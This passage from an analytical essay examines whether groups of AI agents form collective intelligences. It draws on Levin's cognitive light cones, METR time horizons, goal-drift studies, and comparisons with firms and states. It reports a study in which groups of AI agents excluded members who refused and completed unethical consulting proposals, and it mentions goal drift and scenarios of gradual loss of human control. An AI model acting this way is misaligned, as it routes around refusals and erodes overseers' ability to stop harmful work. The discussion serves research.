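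Human groups shift in the same direction as the models, apparently because they focus more on consequences. The models instead seemed to give less weight to moral rules or to become more impartial between friends and strangers. In either case, the individual ratings changed, so this is evidence that members influenced one another, not that the group had a separate opinion.

### A goal or a side effect

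The AI consultancies tested by Shen and colleagues come closer to having goals of their own. The consultancies' tasks were based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. On a seven-point ethics scale, proposals from single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on average than those from groups running the same model. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. A language model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap.

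When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on with those who were willing. The group could therefore finish a proposal that some of its members had rejected, which clearly made it harder to stop than a single agent. It isn't clear that the group had a goal its members didn't, even though it resembled an organisation pursuing a goal in spite of its members. The client's request had set the goal, and each agent might just have written to whichever colleagues were helping.

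A group can produce an outcome that nobody intended without having it as a goal. Drivers who all leave work at five o'clock cause a traffic jam, but the jam is only a side effect. Something with a goal tries another way when it meets an obstacle, as a driver heading home takes another road if the usual one is closed. The traffic doesn't adjust to keep the jam going when enough people leave earlier, so the jam just disappears.

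By this standard, the naming game provides no evidence of a group goal, since nobody tested whether the group would find another way to reach a result. De Marzo and colleagues' groups resist small disturbances, because an agent that changes its mind soon comes under pressure to change it back. Magnets also resist small disturbances, and the researchers predict the groups' tipping points with an equation from the physics of magnets, so what Dennett calls the physical stance works well enough here.

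A firm can develop a more convincing goal without anyone planning it. Suppose a gym keeps any change to its telephone menu that reduces cancellations and reverses any change that increases them. The menu may eventually become so confusing that few customers manage to cancel, although no employee designed it for that purpose. If a regulator bans one obstacle, the same process will probably produce another. A manager might also have designed such a menu on purpose, and the menu alone wouldn't show which had happened.

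Researchers could look for the same persistence in an AI consultancy. They could reject its first harmful proposal and see whether it produces another that serves the same goal, even though each agent would refuse the whole task if given it alone. They could also show every agent the whole task. If the harmful proposals then stop, the harm was probably a side effect of dividing up the work.

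## Cognitive light cones and how far a system's goals reach

A system that gets around obstacles may have a small goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, or a very large one, such as restoring a forest. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed a way to compare the sizes of goals in any kind of system. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he draws the boundary of an individual around the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. He calls the region inside this boundary a cognitive light cone.

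The name "cognitive light cone" comes from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places that light from it has time to reach. On a diagram with time running upwards and space sideways, those places form a cone. Levin's diagrams use the same axes, with all three dimensions of space squeezed into one. The part below the present stands for what the system can remember, the part above for what it can anticipate, and the width for how far away it can sense and act. A tick has a tiny cone because it has little memory and responds only to what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks nobody could make it care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks.

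Levin uses "goal" as a control engineer would. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and compares again. Anything that keeps correcting towards some state in this way has a goal, whether or not it is conscious. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, contrast a bacterium with a person. The bacterium tracks the sugar around it and is more likely to change direction when conditions get worse. The person can buy sugar for a cake, but can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond the person's own life.

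Distance and time alone are a poor guide to what a system can do. A thermostat that controlled a seed store on another continent for a hundred years would have an enormous cone on the 2019 diagram. The later version adds dimensions, including how complex the goals are and how many different ways the system can reach them. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a fairly large area but has little reach in time.

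Levin is not always consistent about what belongs inside the cone. He defines it as the events that a system both measures and tries to regulate, but in one place he writes that anything outside it is "mentally inaccessible" to the system. An astronomer can study a galaxy without trying to change it, so the galaxy is mentally accessible but falls outside the cone as he defines it. Pezzulo and Levin also tie the cone to goals, describing it as the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. This stricter reading is more useful for AI, since language models can discuss almost anything.

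### How cells come to share a goal

Levin developed the idea to explain how cells that each keep themselves alive can also build and repair organs. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a lost leg, and the growth stops when the leg is complete, even though no single cell could measure the leg's length.

Much of Levin's explanation is electrical. Cells connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, channels that let charged particles pass from one cell to the next. An isolated cell responds to conditions at its own surface, while a connected cell also responds to its neighbours' voltages. Those voltages depend on the voltages of cells further away, so conditions at the edge of a tissue can influence a cell in the middle.

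If someone cuts thirty cells from a strip of a hundred and each remaining cell responds only to its own surface, most of them are in the same condition as before, and nothing restarts their growth. But if signals from the whole strip reach every cell, all seventy can respond to the missing length. The correct length is then a set point of the network, and no single cell has to store it.

Coupled cells can also share memory. A voltage change that passes through a gap junction does not indicate which cell it started in, so the trace of an event in one cell can affect the others as if the event had happened to them. Pezzulo and Levin call bioelectricity a "cognitive glue" that aligns cells with larger goals.

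Shared stress is another such glue. Levin defines stress as the difference between a system's present condition and the best one for it. If a cell is in the wrong place and its stress signals spread to its neighbours, they can reduce their own stress by changing in ways that let the cell move. The neighbours cooperate without any special mechanism for altruism, since each is still correcting its own condition.

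Levin argues that cells can share too little to form a larger individual, or so much that they become a uniform mass in which every part does the same thing.

### Cancer as a shrinking cone

Cancer is Levin's main example of the reverse process. In his account, a cell that becomes electrically isolated stops receiving the signals that tie it to the body, and goes back to behaving like its single-celled ancestors. It multiplies as much as it can and moves wherever conditions suit it. Its goal shrinks in space from an organ to one cell. It also shrinks in time, from maintaining a body for up to a century to growth that may kill the body, and the cancer with it, within a year. Levin thinks cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, because a healthy cell also works for itself, but its "self" is the whole body.

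The table separates the experiments he cites from what he concludes.

| What researchers did | What happened | Levin's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the organs of tadpoles' faces to the wrong places | The organs took unusual paths and stopped once they formed a largely normal frog face | The cells jointly pursue a target shape |
| Changed the electrical state of flatworms without editing their genes | The worms became permanently two-headed | The target is a stored pattern that an experimenter can rewrite |
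| Reduced the voltage across the membranes of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles | Normal pigment cells turned into spreading cancer cells | Disrupted communication can shrink a cell's cone |
| Increased that voltage in cells with human cancer genes | Tumours that the genes normally cause did not form | Restored communication can keep the cone large |
| Placed plastic barriers between cells, or the same plastic as powder | The barriers caused tumours and the powder did not | The cause is isolation, not the material |

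The results are good evidence that the electrical state of cells affects what they build and whether they form tumours, sometimes with no change in their genes. The tadpole faces also support describing the process as having a goal in the engineer's sense, because the organs reached their usual arrangement by routes they don't normally take. But the summaries are Levin's, and his own laboratory did the tadpole work. These experiments also didn't measure a cognitive light cone. In 2019 Levin wrote that the diagrams still had to be filled in with data from cancer cells and tumours.

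A biologist could accept every result and explain the barriers without mentioning goals or selves, by saying that neighbouring cells send signals that restrain growth, so blocking the signals lets cells grow. Levin's interpretation would have an advantage if it predicted something more, such as that cancer cells correct disturbances over shorter distances and times than healthy cells do.

Some facts about cancer don't fit well with a cone the size of one cell. A spreading cancer cell travels much further than a healthy cell that stays in place, and some biologists regard a tumour as an organ that can take over other cells. Levin does allow for sizes in between, and mentions teratomas, tumours that contain organised tissue such as teeth and hair but don't form a working body.

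A smaller cone isn't always a sign of disease. Pezzulo and Levin accept that narrowing a goal can be an intelligent response to new circumstances. *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the cells of some slime moulds feed alone while food is plentiful and gather into a single slug-like body when it runs out.

### Reading, describing and finishing

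A language model can be large in several ways that don't extend the reach of its goals. One is the amount of text it can take in. An instance may have a whole book in its context window, but a system can hold a lot of information without regulating anything, as an archive of a century of weather records does.

An instance of a large language model can write a plan for the next thousand years in a minute. The plan extends the reach of the system's goals only if something keeps checking the world against it and acting on the difference.

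An agent's statements about its own commitments raise the same difficulty. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish "talking like a stable self from being organized like one". They check whether everything that should guide a decision is present when the agent makes it. An agent might mention its budget at one step and its deadline at another, then place an order when neither is in its context window. The full record contains both commitments, but they did not jointly guide the order.

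Researchers have much better data on the length of task a model can finish. The standard measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agents' results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, such a curve has the form

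chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete 75 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at roughly twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works there. The estimate for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

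On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

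The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

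These numbers measure how long a person would need, not the length of a light cone in time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, and nobody tries to divert the agent from its goal.

Still, a long time horizon is indirect evidence that a system can keep pursuing a goal. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault and the agent has to keep returning to its original goal. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. It makes sense to measure light cones the same way, by the size of a system's largest goal rather than the number of its goals.

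The weakness in judgment also limits which goals an agent can pursue. An agent that cannot tell a useful evaluation from a useless one cannot correct its work towards usefulness, just as a thermostat with a broken thermometer cannot keep a room warm, however good the heating. The agent could still pursue a goal such as making every test pass.

### Holding to a goal under pressure

Several experiments come closer to measuring a cone. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. Every agent drifted from its original goal to some extent, and agents drifted further when they had first spent longer on an intermediate goal.

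Newer models are better at sticking to an assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents were told to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market, and recent models mostly resisted direct pressure to do something else. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often kept drifting instead of returning to it. An agent that relies on its predecessor's notes could go wrong in the same way.

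*Push Your Agent* (2026) tests a simpler kind of persistence by checking whether an agent keeps going until it has verifiably completed a stated amount of work. Even strong agents struggled with large amounts, although one of the two benchmarks had only 36 tasks.

These studies show whether an agent keeps a goal, but not how far away or how far into the future it can still correct a problem. A disturbance test could measure this. Suppose the online shop tells an agent to deliver every order within three days throughout December. The agent can book couriers, move stock between warehouses and write to suppliers.

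Researchers would first run a simulated December without trouble and record what the agent did. They would then run it again with a disturbance, such as a courier that stops working, once with the agent free to respond and once with its earlier actions simply replayed. The difference gives a score:

correction = 1 − (late orders when the agent responds) / (late orders when its earlier actions are replayed)

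If the replay leads to 40 late orders and the responding agent has 10, the correction is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the agent repaired all the damage, and 0 means that it repaired none.

The next step is to move the disturbance further away in space or time. The courier's failure affects deliveries in the same town today. A parts shortage at a factory abroad might not affect them for three weeks, and by then it would be too late to order more. The agent's reach in space or time is the greatest distance or delay at which the correction stays above an agreed level, such as 0.5.

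Researchers should also block the first workaround the agent tries. If the agent switches to a backup courier only because a rule tells it to, it will fail when the backup is unavailable too. An agent with a more robust goal will look for a third option. Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition attributed to the psychologist William James.

Other runs could add unrelated work, messages that urge a different goal, or notes from an agent that had neglected deliveries. The test has to last long enough for these to take effect. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that drift builds up gradually and may not show in short tests.

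This test would leave some disputes about measurement open, because the 0.5 level is a convention and the result depends on the agent's tools. An agent that loses its email account can no longer warn a supplier, so its cone shrinks even though the model is the same. This is consistent with Levin's definition, which includes the power to act, but it means the cone belongs to the whole system rather than to the trained model.

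Researchers also have no agreed way to combine the dimensions. One agent might correct problems on another continent but only for a day, while another protects a single warehouse for a year, so neither cone contains the other. Levin calls his metric "semi-quantitative". In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) draw on his work to propose profiles of AI agents based on disturbances and long-term monitoring. A profile avoids reducing different abilities to one number, but it doesn't provide a simple ranking by size.

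### From a single reply to a firm

The table applies these distinctions to four systems. The entries in the last column are judgments about what a disturbance test would probably find.

| System | What it takes in | How far ahead it can describe | What it can finish | The goal it holds to when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply from a model | The text in its context window | Any distance | One answer | A good answer, until the reply ends |
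| An agent with stored memory, on a task of several days | Its context window, plus files it can look up | Any distance | Some software tasks that take a skilled person many hours | The assigned task, as long as its instructions and notes survive |
| An AI group | More than any one member can read | Any distance | Depends on how well the work divides | The joint task, if members pass on what the others need |
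| A firm | Reports from all its staff and software | As far as its planners care to look | Projects lasting many years | Contracts and strategies that outlast the people who made them |

Within a single reply, an instance can notice a wrong sum and correct it, which is a modest feedback loop. This correction stops when the reply ends. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that language models rebuild their objective from the latest prompt at every turn, and so lose earlier commitments under social pressure. This is a fair description of an instance that has no record of the earlier conversation, but it is too strong for recent agents, many of which resisted pressure well in the trading simulation.

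An agent with stored memory can use its saved notes to compare the state of its work with a goal set days before. But memory is only one part of what keeps a long task going. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes memory from the ability to pause and resume a task, stored skills, lasting changes to the surroundings, and continuing permission to act. An agent might remember its December target and still be unable to pursue it because its access to the courier's website has expired.

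One objection is that the goal belongs to the user. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents in the Large* that most designs treat agents as tools for limited tasks that a user specifies. If the shop's owner cancels the December target, the agent should drop it, and anyone who edits the file containing the target changes what the agent pursues.

A system can have a real goal even if others can change it. When experimenters changed the electrical pattern stored in flatworms, the worms grew two heads to match the new target, but this isn't taken to mean that ordinary flatworms have no target. Similarly, a good employee can have the goal of finishing a project and still stop work when the manager cancels it.

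The agent lacks a source of new goals. Pezzulo and Levin argue that organisms have to decide for themselves what to do from the beginning of life, whereas people supply the goals of most AI systems. Organisms do not choose all their goals either, since evolution made them need food, but a hungry animal sets itself many smaller goals that nobody gave it. An agent also sets subgoals, such as finding another courier, though these normally serve a purpose that came from somebody else. It is reasonable to say that the agent holds a goal its owner set. The size of its cone depends on the goal it holds to, regardless of how independent the agent is.

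A group of AI instances can read more than any one instance, but its cognitive light cone is larger only if it corrects disturbances that no member could correct alone with the same budget. Researchers could check this by running the December test on the whole group and on single members, and replacing some of the group's members halfway through. The AI consultancies that worked around unwilling members may have passed a crude version of the replacement step.

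Levin's account of cells suggests two ways a group can fail. If its members share too little, they would behave like uncoupled cells, each finishing its own piece while deliveries fail. If they all copy the same opinion, the group resembles a uniform mass of cells. On HiddenBench, the best groups avoided both faults by sharing facts instead of conclusions.

The comparison with cancer is weaker. Pezzulo and Levin write that "robot cancer" is not yet a problem because engineers build machines from parts with very little autonomy. An AI group has capable parts, and a coder that forgets the shop's promise not to track customers is pursuing a narrower goal than the group's. But a cancer cell in Levin's account returns to an older goal of its own, while the coder is doing exactly what the coordinator asked, so better instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

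Of the four, **a firm** most clearly has a large cone. It looks for another supplier if it loses its main one, and it may spend thirty years repaying a loan. Levin suggests rewarding and punishing human groups to test whether they behave like a single learner. A regulator does something similar when it fines a company and watches what changes.

A firm's cone does not contain the cones of all its members. A company managed entirely by quarterly results may plan less far ahead than an employee saving for a grandchild's education. Levin expects cones at different levels to overlap in this way, and systems and their parts to pursue goals that are not always compatible.

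A large cone also doesn't prove that a system is collective. A person who works for the welfare of the next century can have a larger cone than a committee that cares only about this week's agenda. Galton's crowd was accurate but had no cone, because nobody in it was trying to bring about a joint result.

### Whether all intelligence is collective

Levin would reject the contrast between a person and a committee. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), he writes that "all intelligence is collective intelligence", because each of us consists of cells that together produce goals and memories belonging to the whole. Watson and Levin add in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* (2023) that individuals like us differ less from swarms and colonies than it first appears.

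Falandays and colleagues argue for the thesis by elimination. They find interacting parts behind the intelligence of animal groups, bodies, brains, small groups of people and cultures, and ask what is left to count as individual intelligence if every case works this way. Their four conditions for collective intelligence are a group of individuals, a way for them to interact, self-organisation that results from the interaction, and behaviour that is adaptive for the group.

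The brain is the hardest case, because a sceptic can say that at some point in evolution it became a single unit. Falandays and colleagues give three replies. First, neurons compete for input during development, and they compete when the brain chooses between interpretations of an ambiguous picture. Second, brain regions form temporary coalitions for each task without a central controller selecting them. Third, the activity of individual neurons can change over days while behaviour stays the same. For example, rats that had mastered a maze could still navigate it after the responses of cells involved in navigation shifted. Falandays and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cultures of rodent and human brain cells, grown on electrodes, got better at the video game Pong after as little as five minutes.

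If the thesis is true and everything intelligent is collective, then an intelligent language model is a collective intelligence, but so is a person doing a crossword alone. The thesis doesn't distinguish between a single reply, a group of AIs and a firm. It also doesn't imply that everything collective is intelligent, so someone first has to show that a model is intelligent, and calling it collective afterwards adds no information about it.

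*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, an earlier statement of Levin's framework, says that all known cognitive agents are collective intelligences "because we are all made of parts". But having parts cannot be enough to make something a collective intelligence, since a brick has parts too.

The four conditions of Falandays and colleagues are stricter, and it isn't obvious that a trained model meets them. The units of its network interact, and nobody designs what each one comes to detect. But a single training algorithm adjusts them all to reduce one overall error, and good predictions don't help keep a unit in existence. In Falandays's simulated network, by contrast, each node adjusts itself to keep its activity near a target, and useful behaviour emerges from these separate adjustments. The argument from shifting neurons doesn't apply to a trained model either, because its weights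 stay fixed after training.

People can also accept that all intelligence is collective and still deny that language models are agents. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) open *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* with the sentence "All intelligence is collective intelligence", then describe language models as products of collective intelligence that do not choose among goals of their own.

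Defenders have a good reply to the charge that the thesis is empty. Pezzulo and Levin say it matters how far the parts are integrated and aligned, not simply that there are parts. Falandays and colleagues see a continuum of interdependence, with human brains near one end. They expect this view to help researchers focus on observable mechanisms, such as competition and consensus building, and to let people who study brains and people who study groups learn from one another. Similarly, knowing that all matter consists of atoms does not distinguish iron from water, but it helps a chemist decide what to examine.

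A related complaint is that broad definitions make cognition trivial by extending it to anything that responds to its surroundings. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), including Levin, answer in *Cognition spaces* that this is a matter for experiment, and that researchers should try the tools of behavioural science on unfamiliar systems to find out where they help.

That is a sound defence of a research programme, but it moves the interesting question from whether a system is collective to how closely its parts depend on one another. Harré and colleagues propose to measure this with a whole-minus-parts score, like the one Riedl used for groups of instances. The units of a single network can do almost nothing apart, which puts the network close to the brain's end of the continuum, where a collective looks more like an individual than a crowd. The instances in an AI group can each work alone,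 so the group is further from that end. Galton's visitors did not interact, so they are outside the continuum.

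## Whether models, firms and states are one kind of system

A neural network, an AI group and a crowd can all have a place on a scale of interdependence, but so can a mountain and a giraffe on a scale of height. People who compare AI systems with firms or states may be making any of four claims, from the strongest to the weakest:

- They are one kind of system. Someone who knows firms well can predict a wide range of things about an AI group, including things that nobody has yet compared.
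- They obey the same limits. Knowledge of firms predicts certain failures in AI groups, but not much else.
- They are worth comparing. Firms suggest questions to ask and remedies to try, but researchers have to test each one again on AI.
- They share a vocabulary. Words such as "team" and "manager" are convenient and predict nothing.

The test in each case is how much we can predict about one system from another. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one piece of pure gold knows it for every other piece. Fewer predictions carry over between sharks and dolphins. A biologist could guess the outline of one from the other, because water slows down any shape that isn't streamlined, but would be wrong to guess that dolphins have gills because sharks do. Water limits the shape of both animals, but that doesn't make them the same kind of animal.

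Research on attention, coordination, reporting, delegation and the spread of errors is good evidence that AI groups and organisations are subject to the same limits. Several authors have argued for a view closer to the strongest claim.

### The case for one kind

The fullest version of the case combines the work of several authors:

1. Markets, bureaucracies and machines all reduce the world to standard inputs and look for patterns in them, as Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*.
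2. A group can do things that none of its members could do or even understand. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas make this point in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*.
3. States and AI systems with many agents pose the same problems of control, according to *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024).
4. Roles and rules hold such a group together, whoever or whatever fills the roles. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue this too.
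5. The same mathematics describes how all these systems change, as Hallgren (2026) proposes in *Towards a Langlands Program for Collective Intelligence*.
6. Systems that are alike in all these ways are one kind, so experience with markets, firms and states tells us how AI groups will behave.

None of these authors defends the whole argument, and some of them claim much less than its conclusion.

### Prices, forms and patterns

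In Danzig's account, a market reduces the world to prices, a bureaucracy to boxes on a form and a machine to digits. Each then finds patterns without identifying their causes. Johannes Kepler similarly discovered that the planets move in ellipses but couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton provided the explanation about two thirds of a century later. Danzig thinks that markets, junior officials and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) can find patterns as Kepler did but can't explain them the way Newton did.

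This account predicts that a system that gets information about people only through standard inputs will handle unusual cases badly, whether it is a licensing office or an automated telephone menu. It also predicts that such a system will have trouble explaining its decisions.

However, Danzig applies the description only to the lower levels of a bureaucracy, because senior officials can ask why a pattern holds. It therefore doesn't fit a whole firm or state. Machines also fit it less well than they did in 2022, when Danzig called insight into causes "an exclusively human power". Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Unlike a market price, a proof gives reasons why a statement must be true,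 though these aren't causal explanations. Language models also accept ordinary sentences, so a person can tell them about a circumstance that no form covers.

An official and a program can also fail in different ways at the same job. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on cases that a policy's writers didn't foresee. An official can use such a case to understand the policy better. A program applies the dividing line it learned in training, sometimes with too much confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think this is also true of language models, although a model that can discuss the purpose of a policy may be able to do part of what the official does.

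Danzig also uses history to make predictions. People once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural and then got used to them, and he expects the same to happen with intelligent machines. He also expects regulation to follow disasters, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission followed the stock market crash of 1929. Both predictions are reasonable, but they are about how people react to the systems rather than how the systems behave. Danzig says people also got used to cars, nuclear weapons and the birth control pill, which are not the same kind of thing as bureaucracies.

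Danzig's aim is modest. He opens with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a group share overlapping features. One cousin may have the same nose as a second, who has the same walk as a third, while the first and third have nothing in common, so we couldn't predict much about the third from the first. Danzig chooses the examples of markets and bureaucracies from which he can learn most about machines. This is a sensible way to compare them, but it doesn't show that they are one kind of system.

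### Groups that outdo their members

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that a Sumerian grain-accounting system was "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe who kept the accounts, because the scribe didn't understand what they did for the economy. They describe language, writing, law and bureaucracy as earlier "intelligence explosions" that each let people think together on a larger scale, and they expect AI to continue the series. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

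Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that corporations are not superintelligences. An aircraft company can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. But a company gains far less on a task that doesn't divide well. If it entered a Go tournament, it could do little better than send its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves.

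This disagreement is partly about what "superintelligent" means. If it means more capable than any individual, an aircraft company is superintelligent at designing airliners. The company doesn't qualify under Genewein and colleagues' standard, which requires a system to outdo large organisations.

Yudkowsky's argument also bears on whether firms can help us predict what AI groups will be able to do. If an idea is too hard for any of a firm's employees, hiring more people of the same ability may not help. AI groups have a similar limit, since extra copies of a model tend to repeat its mistakes. But a developer can replace every member of an AI group with a better model at once, so we can learn little from firms about how capable such a group could become.

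A superintelligence also might not be a group. Genewein and colleagues consider four routes to one: larger versions of existing systems, new methods, AI that improves AI, and large collectives of agents. Development could follow all four in parallel. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas think that the idea of a single giant mind is "almost certainly wrong", and that policies designed to prevent one may be aimed at something that will never exist. The history they cite doesn't justify so much confidence. People had to organise to solve harder problems because nobody could enlarge a scribe's brain. Developers can organise AI systems, but they can also build larger ones.

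### States and the problem of control

*The State as a Model for AI Control and Alignment* argues that states are a precedent for superintelligence, because they unite many different intelligences to achieve goals that no individual could. Some other writers on superintelligence assume that it would have no precedent. The paper compares states with multi-agent AI systems, which it considers the best candidates for practical superintelligence.

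The article finds two problems in both, the principal–agent problem and instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and security. For example, a state that wants to spread its religion and a state that wants to get rich may both build a navy.

If human and artificial agents were one kind, theories about human agents should predict how artificial agents behave. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses AI agents using the economics of principal–agent problems and the law that governs people who act on behalf of others. These theories help identify what can go wrong when somebody delegates a task to an AI agent, but it is harder to predict how large those risks are.

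Suppose a plumber finishes a job in one day and bills for two, because the customer can't tell how long it should take. Economists call the extra day's pay an agency rent. The economist Robin Hanson believes that research on principals and agents is strong evidence against AI agents collecting very large rents. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a scenario in which people gradually lose control of society as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that the research doesn't count against this scenario, because the largest losses occur outside the principal–agent relationship. Economists might be able to use their theory to estimate how much an AI agent would overcharge, but not how likely Christiano's scenario is.

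### Whether human roles suit AI

A court works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas conclude that an AI agent's identity matters less than whether it can perform its role. This implies arrangements that work well for people should often work for AI too.

Liu doubts that models, firms and states are one kind of system. He denies that AI groups are organisations in the human sense, and calls them a "partial organizational analogue". Like organisations, they divide work into roles, coordinate the parts, follow routines, pass work across boundaries and produce joint results. But a human reviewer may be careful because of professional pride or fear of dismissal, while an AI reviewer's behaviour depends on its prompt, tools and permissions. A developer who copies a company's organisation chart therefore doesn't give the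 AI group the motives that made the company's structure work.

Liu compared seven arrangements in a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, then tried four of them with real language models. The table gives the quality of the results in points, with a dash for arrangements he tried only in simulation.

| Arrangement | Simulation, compared with one agent | Real runs, commercial models | Real runs, small open models |
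|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 92.0 | 68.6 |
| Chain of specialists | −6.2 | 89.0 | 76.2 |
| Manager with subordinates | −11.5 | – | – |
| Committee that debates | −42.1 | – | – |
| Market for subtasks | +3.3 | – | – |
| Shared memory | +11.7 | 94.1 | 72.5 |
| Arrangement chosen to suit the task | +14.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |

In the simulation, the three arrangements that most resemble a human office did worst. This is weak evidence about real AI groups, because the simulation's rules included Liu's assumptions about what makes a handover inefficient. Results from runs with real models matched the simulation only in part. With the commercial models, a chain of specialists did slightly worse than a single agent, but with the small models it did better. Each figure comes from only eight or twelve runs.

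Fei and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested designs based on historical governments and found that the best design changed from one language model to another. If results don't carry over reliably between language models, there is little reason to expect them to carry over from people to AI.

### A common mathematics

Hallgren's title refers to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect distant branches of mathematics. He hopes to find similar connections between theories of collective behaviour. He describes any collective by its members, the network through which they influence one another, and the way it assigns credit, which might be through prices, votes or reviews by superiors. Together these make up its structure, *S*. The structure determines how the collective's state, *s*, changes over time:

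d*s*/d*t* = −∇*F*ₛ(*s*)

Here *F*ₛ is the "free energy", which roughly measures how badly the collective's expectations fit what happens. ∇ gives the direction in which *F*ₛ rises fastest, so the minus sign means the collective always moves in the direction that reduces *F*ₛ fastest. *F*ₛ depends on the collective's structure. If the equation were right, anyone who knew the structures of a market and an AI group could predict both by the same method.

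Two systems can obey the same equation without being the same kind of system. A swinging pendulum and some electrical circuits obey the same equation, so an engineer can use one to predict how the other will oscillate, but can't use the pendulum to predict whether the circuit will give someone a shock.

The equation also rules out behaviour that real groups can show. The chain rule gives the rate at which the free energy changes:

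d*F*ₛ/d*t* = ∇*F*ₛ · d*s*/d*t* = −|∇*F*ₛ|² ≤ 0

The free energy therefore falls whenever the state changes, so a collective whose structure stays the same can never return to a state it has left. But a committee can return to a policy it has left. Suppose one member ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the committee keeps voting between its current policy and a rival, it can move from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

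Hallgren could allow for cycles by adding a term to the equation or letting the landscape change with time. But an equation that can fit any behaviour predicts nothing, and each addition of this kind lets the equation fit more behaviours and so predict less.

The most developed of Hallgren's three conjectures connects game theory with the study of systems that change over time. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In some games, these equilibria are also the resting points of a system that moves downhill, and Hallgren suggests that a similar connection may hold much more widely. His other conjectures are that small-scale interactions and large-scale behaviour are systematically linked, and that the hard computing problems in different theories have a common structure. He calls all three "primarily speculative", but his conclusion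 says he has shown that the different theories share one underlying structure. So far he has proposed a research programme, but he hasn't used it to predict an AI group's behaviour from a firm's.

### Systems without intentions

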